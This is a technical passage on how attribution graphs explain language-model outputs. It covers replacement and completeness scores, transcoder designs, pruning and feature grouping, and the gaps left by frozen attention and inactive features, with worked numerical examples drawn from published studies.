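The relation helps in interpreting two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published for the patent-style prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L continues with "telephone". One graph uses a CLT and the other uses PLTs, with ten million features in each case. The CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The PLT graph has a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

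By the formula, the average trace takes about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. Raising the PLT graph's completeness to 0.80 without shortening its paths would raise its replacement score only to about 0.43, so most of the gap comes from path length. The links lead to pruned graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues don't say whether they computed the scores before or after pruning. The formula holds either way, but the scores would differ because pruned nodes count as errors.

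The path lengths for the analogy about capitals (2.3 steps versus 3.7) support the same conclusion, although they leave out the traces that stop early at an error node.

The original model's computation determines how much the CLT's higher replacement score counts in its favor. If 18L does amplify "Copenhagen" in layer after layer, the PLT graph scores lower for showing steps the model takes.

The CLT's advantage extends beyond the patent prompt. Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores over 260 prompts, using unpruned graphs. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change they tried. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

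### Scores on open models

Other groups have since reported scores for models that anyone can download. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, March 2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B). These are the highest published scores mentioned here for CLTs on open models, but they are hard to interpret because Draye and colleagues say only that they obtained them "at low sparsity levels" and don't give the prompts or the number of active features. They also show a single GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77.

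Zhuo and colleagues give much more detail. In November 2026 they compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. Each CLT has 32,768 features per layer, and all four were scored on the same 100 prompts. The designs differ in how they decide which features are active:

- JumpReLU, the function Anthropic used, gives each feature its own threshold.
- Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in every layer.
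- Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so it can use more of them in layers that are hard to reconstruct.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a training batch, then uses fixed thresholds after training.

| Design | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
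| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Per-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer TopK are the cleanest designs to compare, because both use 360 active features per token. Letting the CLT distribute those features freely across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. The completeness scores of all four designs are within 0.013 of one another, and the table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

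JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. JumpReLU had the same target of 360 active features as the others, but its training stalled at 452.

A replacement score means little without the number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes the limiting case, a graph that keeps every neuron of the original MLPs. This graph has no error nodes, so its replacement score is exactly 1.0, but it is far too large to read. Transcoders are useful only if they get a good score with few active units.

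Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared transcoders with neurons at equal numbers of active units, keeping only the most active neurons and treating the rest as error. This supplies part of the comparison missing from the dispute over neuron graphs. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The advantage of transcoders over neurons seems to depend on which transcoders one uses.

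The same paper reports the broadest set of scores measured with a single method. Shabalin and Piotrowski made up to 200 graphs for each of nine public sets of PLTs, using short passages from the Pile. The median replacement score was 0.66 for both Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B). In the Gemma 3 family, it fell as model size increased, from 0.62 at 1B to 0.56 at 4B, 0.50 at 12B and 0.49 at 27B. In Qwen 3, it fell from 0.60 at 1.7B to 0.49 at 8B and 0.40 at 14B, although the PLTs for the 1.7B model come from a different group.

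Longer paths may explain some of the decline, since larger models usually have more layers. The transcoders also differ in size and sparsity, so we shouldn't attribute the decline to the models alone. Still, in a typical graph of Qwen 3 (14B) made with these transcoders, 60% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. A graph with that much unexplained influence is a poor basis for explaining an answer, and the models people most want explained are much larger.

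### Better imitation, lower score

A transcoder's reconstruction error is a fairly good guide to these scores as long as the design stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues found that error and replacement score were highly correlated within each design they tested on GPT-2, but the relationship differed between designs. For example, PLTs with skip connections had lower replacement scores than ordinary PLTs with the same reconstruction error.

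This is partly because reconstruction error counts everything the skip connection passes on as explained by the transcoder, while the replacement score counts only what came from earlier features.

Similarity of outputs is a less reliable guide, as the fine-tuning test on GPT-2 showed. The replacement score may have been lower in that test because the fine-tuning ran all the transcoders together without error correction. A later transcoder could then learn to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes. In an attribution graph, the error nodes have already corrected those mistakes, so the compensation doesn't help and may add error.

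Results with neurons show a similar split between reconstruction and prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP in Gemma 3 (4B) with its most active neurons and a small trained correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. If so, a transcoder can reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately without explaining more of what affects the model's output.

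Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Ameisen and colleagues use both scores to track progress in training and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, rather than optimizing either score for its own sake.

### When scores are not comparable

Most published scores can't be ranked against one another. Qwen 3 (8B) has a median replacement score of 0.49 in one paper and an average of 0.617 in another. The first figure is for PLTs on passages from the Pile, and the second is for a CLT on a mixture of web text, reasoning and instruction data. The numbers of active features also differ. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement is due to the CLT.

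Even similar scores can describe quite different graphs. The best CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base averages 0.617, close to the 0.61 of 18L's patent graph. But its completeness is 0.90 instead of 0.80, which by the formula implies paths of roughly four steps, twice as long as in the patent graph. The Qwen graphs have fewer gaps at each node and more nodes at which a gap can occur. (One of these figures is for a single prompt and the other is an average, so the comparison is rough.)

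Sparsity figures also need care, because some are totals across all layers and others are for a single layer. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has 360 active features across all 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. The transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski describe has 64 in one layer. It is less sparse than the CLT, but anyone who reads both numbers as totals will think it is much sparser.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but without near certainty, and where that token was rare and hadn't already appeared. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied similar filters. These filters exclude trivial predictions, but they also exclude all of the model's mistakes, which a safety reviewer may care about most.

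The scores can also depend on prompt length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scores unpruned graphs of 300 conversations, using sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders. Both scores rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six. A method tested on long conversations could therefore score higher than one tested on single sentences, even if it explains no more of any given prompt.

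Finally, different tools use the same names for different quantities. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), when Neuronpedia scores a user's own selection of features, it counts only the features in the user's groups as explained. A low score may therefore mean only that the user left many features out. Ameisen and colleagues gave their simplified diagrams no score because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that responds to any maths problem.

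### What a good score can conceal

Influence measures the size of an effect but ignores its sign. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −4.9 from another and +0.5 from an error node. The error node supplies less than 5% of the total absolute input, so the feature counts as 95% explained. But the two large inputs almost cancel, leaving a net input of 0.6, of which the error node supplies 0.5. If the feature's threshold is 0.3, it is active only because of the unexplained input from the error node.

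Averaging can also hide a decisive gap. In a hypothetical graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the output gets 0.59 of its input from a "say a capital" feature and 0.41 from a "Texas" feature. The first feature gets all its input from the prompt, and the second from an error node. The replacement score is 0.59 and completeness rounds to 0.80, the same as in the small example above, where the errors were spread evenly. This graph shows why the model named a capital but not how it got from Dallas to Texas, which is the step that makes the question interesting. A reader can tell the two graphs apart only by checking the inputs of the individual features.

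A feature also counts as explained in these scores whether or not anyone understands it. Ameisen and colleagues say that mismatches between people's labels and what features represent are another major source of error, and that the labels are usually much too coarse. A graph full of mislabelled features can have the same scores as one with perfect labels. Leaving the attention patterns unexplained doesn't lower either score.

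Above all, neither score tests whether the steps in the graph are the steps the model took. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could perfectly reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still have learned a different function from the original model's. On those prompts its graphs would have no error, and both scores would be 1.0. To find the discrepancy, someone would have to try other prompts or intervene on the original model.

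Retraining a transcoder gives some idea of how much its features can vary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 (4B), changing only the random starting point. In transcoders with about 256,000 features, the features that had a close match in the other transcoder accounted for only about 20% of all feature activations. Two graphs of the same answer could therefore have nearly equal scores but explain the answer through largely different features.

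## Pruning and grouping: how a readable graph is cut from a full one

The averages Ameisen and colleagues report over 260 prompts describe full graphs, but readers see much smaller ones. Software first prunes most of the nodes and edges. Researchers then usually pick out a small part of what remains, merge features into groups and draw the result as a diagram. Both steps discard part of the computation, and a reader can't tell from the diagram alone how much.

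### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues publish pseudocode for pruning, which prunes nodes first and then edges. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output. Starting with the most influential, it keeps nodes until their combined influence reaches a threshold, by default 80% of the total for all nodes, and deletes the rest.

In the small graph with one input token and two features, the nodes rank as follows:

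| Node | Influence on the output | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | 0.59 | 29% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 56% |
| F2 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Error node into the output | 0.20 | 90% |
| Error node into F1 | 0.11 | 95% |
| Error node into F2 | 0.10 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.05 instead of 1 because a path counts once at every node it passes through, so keeping 80% of this sum doesn't mean keeping 80% of the explanation. Here the cut falls right after F2, so the algorithm keeps the token and both features and deletes all three error nodes. The pruned graph looks like a complete account of the output, but 41% of the influence on the output starts at the deleted nodes.

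To prune edges, the software scores each one by multiplying the share of the target's input that the edge supplies by the target's influence on the output. With the original shares, the edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The edge from F1 to the output scores 0.3, because the output has a weight of 1. The software keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score. Before this step, the pseudocode rescales the inputs of the surviving nodes so that they sum to 1 again, so the 98% refers to the graph left after node pruning, not the full graph.

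With these settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though the exact figures depend on prompt length. Deleting nodes probably accounts for most of the drop in edges. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep about a hundredth of the edges, and the edge threshold would only have to remove four-fifths of those.

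Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the thresholds by hand, trying to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for people to interpret.

Some evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output.

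But influence is calculated without regard to sign, so pruning can remove an input that decides whether a feature is active. In the earlier example of a feature whose two large inputs almost cancel, pruning would remove the small edge from the error node before the two large ones, even though that small edge determines whether the feature is active.

On long prompts, the software may never compute part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build graphs step by step from the output. At each step, the software estimates which of the nodes found so far are the most influential and computes their inputs. It stops after a set number of nodes. Nodes it hasn't yet explored count as errors in these estimates.

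By default, the *circuit-tracer* library stops at 7,500 feature nodes, according to Hanna and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen used the same limit, then pruned with the usual 80% and 98% thresholds. They argue that the remaining features are unlikely to be important and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Their argument is plausible, but the limit means a graph can be missing features before anyone prunes it.

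### Error nodes can be pruned too

The pseudocode ranks error nodes with all the others and doesn't exempt them from deletion. Hanna and colleagues write that *circuit-tracer* prunes with the same algorithm, which would mean error nodes can also be deleted from graphs of open models.

Pruning doesn't always remove error nodes first, since a single error node can easily have more influence than a single feature. The published graph of the malware request still shows many of them. In other graphs, the error may be spread over many nodes that each have little influence, and pruning could remove most of them even if their combined influence is large.

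A published graph may show few error nodes because the transcoder is good or because pruning removed most of them. The same ambiguity affects statistics computed after pruning, such as the error-node influence that the classifier in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts attribution graphs to diffusion models, by contrast always keeps the error nodes when it prunes, although it can still cut their edges. It also reports an error from pruning that most other papers leave out. In a full graph, the edges into a node add up to the value they explain, but after pruning they no longer do. With the default settings, pruning removes more than half the nodes and about nine-tenths of the edges, and it raises the average relative error in these sums by about four percentage points.

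### What a smaller graph costs

Ameisen and colleagues use another made-up acronym to show the effect of the node threshold. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model adds "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness. The next 82 add 0.13, and the 99 after that add only 0.04. The gain per node shrinks, but no threshold stands out as a natural place to stop. A reader might need only 27 nodes to understand the main route to "SG", but would need far more than 55 to rule out a second one.

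At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input is unexplained. Part of this comes from the transcoder's errors and part from pruning, but the table doesn't separate them because it has no row for the unpruned graph. The distinction matters because a reader with the full graph can restore pruned features by raising the threshold, but can't recover what the transcoder failed to capture.

The graph is also unusually small. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

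A heavily pruned graph can still be a good one. One can get a sparse graph of GPT-2 by training the transcoder to use fewer features, or by training it to use more and pruning the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues compare these methods in their joint post and find that combining the two gives the best replacement scores for a given final size. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, so a graph with 20 features per token would start from a transcoder trained to use 100 to 200.

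### Three scores for the same picture

Once a graph has been pruned, its scores depend on what happens to the missing parts. Suppose someone deletes F2 from the small graph by hand. The picture now shows the input leading to F1 and F1 leading to the output. F1 still gets 0.8 of its input from the token, but the output has lost the node that supplied half of its input. There are at least three ways to compute the replacement score:

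- **Count the deleted part as error.** The output gets 0.3 of its input from F1 and 0.7 from errors, old and new. The score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- **Rescale the remaining inputs.** F1 supplied 0.3 and the error node 0.2, so their shares become 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- **Hide the error nodes as well and rescale again.** All of the remaining influence runs from the token through F1, so the score is 1.0.

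The full graph scored 0.59. Only the first method guarantees that deleting a feature can't improve the score. With rescaling, a publisher could raise the score by deleting the features that depend most on error nodes, which are the ones a careful reader would want to see.

Ameisen and colleagues score pruned graphs with the first method, so pruned nodes count as error in their figures for the acronym. Neuronpedia's scores for a user's own selection follow the same principle. The published pseudocode rescales only to choose edges. However, anyone who applies the score formulas directly to a pruned graph's edges will rescale unintentionally and get the equivalent of 0.48, or 1.0 if pruning has also removed the error nodes.

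The choice of method also affects completeness. For the graph without F2, completeness is 0.42 with the first method, 0.68 with the second and 1.0 with the third. A pruned graph's score is hard to interpret unless the publisher names the method.

### From pruned graph to diagram

Even 55 nodes are too many for a figure in a paper. The published diagrams, with boxes such as "Texas" and "say DAG", show only the part of the pruned graph that the researchers consider most noteworthy, with related features merged into supernodes.

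Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs tended to be even more specific. A diagram of single features would miss what the prompts have in common.

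How the researchers group features depends on the claim they want to make. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects or edges. In general, they want a group's members to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering based on decoder vectors or the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

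Some features fit their supernode's label only loosely. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues keep such features if they share something relevant to the prompt. This is defensible, since the feature's response to "synergy" is irrelevant on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the label will think the features match it much more closely than they do.

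The arrows between groups also depend on the grouping. If $T$ is the target group and $S$ the source group, the weight of the arrow is

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the scaled edge from $s$ to $t$, and $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets all its input from outside, including 0.4 from $S$. The other gets half its input from the first feature and 0.1 from $S$. The arrow has a weight of (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.30. If the researchers leave the second feature out of the group, the weight becomes 0.40, although nothing about the model has changed.

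Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is somewhat subjective, takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They don't measure how coherent the groups are, and leave readers to check whether the groups make sense. Readers can partly do this, because the interactive pages show each group's features and the text that activates them.

The omissions are harder to check because Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams. The diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features, and this would lower their scores. For example, a diagram of 36 + 59 without its general maths features would score low even if it showed exactly how the model found the last digit.

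This is a good reason not to judge a diagram by its score alone, but it doesn't justify withholding the score. The people presenting the diagram are also the ones who decide which features are "boring". Readers lose little if a feature for "this is a maths problem" is missing, but they lose a rival explanation if the missing feature stands for a memorised answer. With a low score, they would at least know that there is a lot to ask about.

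Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work take a more principled approach by comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that appear in all of them. This would replace the researcher's judgment with a rule, although someone would still have to choose the family. The rule would remove whatever represents "capital" if the prompts were all questions about state capitals, but might keep it if they were a mixed set of geography questions.

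### Automated grouping

Several groups have tried to automate the choice of supernodes, mostly to save time. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Its method, which first appeared in November 2025, groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts.

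A language model picks out the main concepts in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and writes four or five probe prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software records where each feature is most active in each probe. One feature at layer 20 of Gemma 2 (2B) peaks on "is" in the original prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the software labels it "Say (capital)".

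Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles. Some features respond to the same word in at least 80% of the probes, and others respond to a family of related words. The rules label diffuse features with a relationship, and treat features that peak on function words from layer 7 onwards as promoting the next word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and the software drops those that behave inconsistently. Anyone can look up which rule put a feature in its group, which isn't possible when someone groups features by eye.

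The Dallas graph had 1,182 features after a first selection, and the method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. The resulting diagram has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

The automated diagram scores higher, but it contains about 22 times as many features, and adding features tends to raise the score under Neuronpedia's method. The scores also depend only on which features are included, so shuffling the 458 features into eight meaningless groups would not change them.

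Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by suppressing the features for another state and its capital and amplifying the features for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 other states with the automated Texas groups, and for 38 with the hand-made ones. Random features, matched in number and layer, never worked. Choosing the most influential features regardless of label worked for at most six states, even with about 100 features.

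The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the right reasons. But 21 features chosen by hand did almost as well as the automated groups, so most of the features that raised the diagram's score added little on this test. The comparison also tests only the choice of Texas features, because both versions used the automated method for the other states.

The method redirected the answer in 72.8% of cases across all pairs of states, compared with 77.8% for questions about book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These are best-case rates, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features for each pair, searched for a strength that worked and counted the best result, though their control groups had the same advantage. They tuned the rules on pilot graphs but did not test how sensitive the results are to the thresholds. All four subjects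 involve two-step factual questions in English.

Arora and colleagues use another automated method for neuron graphs, based on a similarity measure that penalises pairs of neurons with opposite effects on the output. They point out that grouping had previously been entirely manual, so it was unclear what properties a good supernode should have. Pruning also limits this method, because a neuron has no data on prompts where it was pruned, so the method can compare two neurons only on prompts where both survived.

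*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests an automated pipeline on 15 reference graphs from the *circuit-tracer* project. The paper calls its grouping method naive because the method ignores each feature's layer and token position, as well as the edges between features. It could therefore merge two features with similar meanings even if one feeds into the other, which would hide a step of the computation from the reader.

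All these methods make the grouping easier to repeat, which matters for comparing hundreds of graphs. But they don't show that the groups are the units the model uses, and each still leaves out features that don't fit.

### What a publisher needs to state

A reader can't judge how much of a graph is missing without some information that only the publisher has. Most of it would fit in a caption:

- Any limit on the number of features before pruning, and the number of nodes and edges in the graph at that stage.
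- The thresholds for nodes and edges, and whether error nodes were exempt from pruning.
- Both scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the diagram, with everything deleted counted as error.
- The members of each supernode, and the rule or the reason for grouping them.
- The most influential features missing from the diagram, with a short reason for leaving each one out.

Readers can't tell from the thresholds alone what was pruned, because the same 80% threshold can remove mostly features from one graph and mostly error nodes from another. Thresholds also vary. The *circuit-tracer* package keeps 98% of edge influence by default, an example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues keeps 95%, and Birardi and Paulo keep 85%.

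Reporting scores at each stage would show where the losses occur. For the small graph without F2, a publisher would report a replacement score of 0.59 before the deletion and 0.24 after it. A reader would then know that the transcoder left 0.41 unexplained and that the person who drew the diagram removed another 0.35 by deleting F2, and could ask about that feature.

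## Attention and silent features: omissions that leave no mark

Even if a publisher reports the scores at every stage of pruning, readers won't learn about everything that is missing, because the full graph already omits inactive features and the reasons attention heads attended to the tokens they did. Neither omission adds anything to the error nodes, so a graph can have a replacement score close to 1 and still lack the step that decided the answer.

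### What freezing attention removes

Each attention head has two parts. The query–key (QK) circuit sets how much one position takes from each earlier position, and the output–value (OV) circuit sets what gets copied. For a query position $q$, which receives information, and a key position $k$, which may supply it, the head computes a score

$$s_{q,k} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

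$$\alpha_{q,k} = \frac{e^{s_{q,k}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{q,j}}}$$

(The formulas leave out a scaling factor and, for many models, an adjustment for position.) These weights make up the attention pattern and depend on what is active at both positions. The local replacement model freezes them, so an edge shows what the OV circuit carried but nothing about the QK circuit.

Suppose an attention head at the end of a prompt gives three earlier tokens scores of 3, 1 and 0. The resulting attention weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head copies mostly from the first token. Now suppose a feature on that token supplies 2 of its 3 points. Without the feature, the token's weight would drop to 0.42 and the head would copy half as much from it. The attribution graph has no edge for this effect, and if the feature does nothing else, pruning will remove it.

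The usual tests on the original model don't reveal the effect either. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they hold the attention patterns at their values from the unmodified run. In the example, they could suppress the feature completely and the head would still copy with a weight of 0.84. Freezing attention is still common practice, and Hanna and Ameisen did it for their Qwen 3 graphs in 2026.

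Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention isn't central to the computation. They report that leaving attention out makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts, and they publish two of these examples.

### "Aunt Sally"

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". It shows that the model output "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, but not why the attention heads copied that word instead of another, such as "visiting".

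Researchers already had a good idea of the answer. Language models learn induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that came after the current one last time. At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" came after the first "Aunt". Researchers had found this mechanism with earlier methods in tiny models with two attention layers and no MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be seen as a step backwards.

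Those tiny models also show why the scores don't reflect the problem. They have no MLP layers for a transcoder to replace, so an attribution graph would contain only tokens and logits, with no error nodes. Completeness and replacement scores would both be 1.0 on every prompt, although the graph would never explain why a head attended where it did.

### The end of World War II

With "Aunt Sally", a reader can at least guess the missing step. The other published failure is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, the main input to that answer is a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)". The graph also shows a direct path from the token "B" in the options.

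This shows where the letter came from, but not how the model picked 1945. If Haiku just tended to choose the middle option, the heads would attend to B for a different reason but could copy the same information, and the graph might look much the same. A reader therefore couldn't use the graph to tell knowledge from a lucky guess.

Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that appear to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. They then sketched a mechanism in which the model copies the letter B onto the tokens for 1945, a "correct answer" feature activates there, and attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to that feature and retrieve the letter.

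They stress that much of this is conjecture. The model might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared marker, called a binding ID, and use it to find the letter directly. The original graph can't show which of the two methods the model uses.

### Features that are off

Attribution graphs show only active features, so an analyst has to consider at most a few hundred per token out of tens of millions. But sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature was inactive.

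Ameisen and colleagues found such a case when they studied how Haiku responds to questions about people. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan. "Michael Batkin" is an invented name, so nothing suppresses them and they stay active.

Suppose the rest of the prompt contributes 4 to a "can't answer" feature and the Michael Jordan features contribute −5. The total is −1, which is below the feature's threshold, so its activation and every edge out of it are 0. By default, the software doesn't draw the feature, so the graph doesn't show the −5 either.

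Nothing else in the graph reveals the omission. The inputs of the remaining nodes still add up exactly, and the transcoder may have reconstructed the MLP output perfectly with that feature off. The graph shows a path from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" but doesn't show that the name also stopped the model from declining to answer.

This matters most when the model is wrong. If it invents facts about someone it knows little about, this may be partly because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features. A graph of the invented answer would show how the model arrived at the words, but not why it answered at all.

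### Recovering silent features from paired prompts

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. In the example above, the feature's activation is 0 on the Jordan prompt and 4 on the Batkin prompt, so the comparison reveals it. Once an analyst knows which inactive feature to look for, the software can add it to the Jordan graph along with its negative inputs.

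They expect this strategy to be essential to many future analyses, but it depends on the analyst choosing the right contrast. Comparing Michael Jordan with another famous athlete would reveal features that distinguish the two, but it would miss the "can't answer" features, which would be off in both cases. An analyst who doesn't already suspect that familiarity matters has little reason to compare Jordan with an invented name like Michael Batkin.

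A more automatic approach would be to switch off each active feature in turn and see which inactive ones come on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this but don't report results. It would work in the example, because removing the −5 brings the total back to 4. But if two separate groups of features each contributed −5, removing either group would leave the total at −1, and the search would find nothing.

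Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't easily solve the problem either. Any two features have a fixed connection strength, called a virtual weight, which shows how one would affect the other through the residual stream. Many large virtual weights link features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active together:

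$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. If feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two are never active together, so the numerator is 0 and the connection disappears. The filter therefore gives the same result for a connection that always suppresses its target as for one that does nothing.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

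In July 2025, four months after the original graphs, Anthropic published a partial fix for how the graphs handle attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. They call these contributions QK attributions.

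They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each vector becomes a sum of active features, a constant bias and a leftover error. The score is then

$$s_{q,k} = \Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + b + \epsilon_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j + b + \epsilon_k\Big)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions those features write in, $b$ is the bias, and $\epsilon_q$ and $\epsilon_k$ are the errors. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair, and the terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features on each side there are more than 10,000 terms, so the software sorts them by size.

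A reader also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. Here the original graphs run into a combinatorial problem, because information can travel between distant transcoder features through any sequence of heads. If each layer has 16 heads and information can also bypass them, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, sequences across five layers. Autoencoder features at every layer break the journey into single steps, and the contribution of head $h$ to the attention part of an edge becomes a simple product:

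$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

The source and target features are $s$ and $t$, $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit, and $\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$ is how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. A reader can follow an edge to the heads that carry it, and from there to the pairs of features that made those heads attend.

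Leaving out transcoders means losing linearity in the MLPs, so Kamath and colleagues have to trace effects through the original MLP using gradients. They warn that the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt at hand.

### The two failures again

For "Aunt Sally", the new method shows both halves of the mechanism. At the first mention of the name, some heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because features for a first name match features for a title that precedes a name. These heads copy information onto "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. At the second "Aunt", another small set of heads attends to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it names an aunt or uncle.

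Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where the QK circuits of selected heads read them. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier kind of test could provide, because the intervention works by changing the attention patterns.

They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers normally compensate when an earlier head stops attending. Freezing attention during a test can therefore make a small group of heads look more important than it is when the model runs normally.

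Even this account is simplified. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and the features for aunts' and uncles' names separately match one another. Kamath and colleagues found several other interactions, including a general tendency of these heads to attend to names. They also left out the effect of position, although it should matter if a prompt mentions several aunts.

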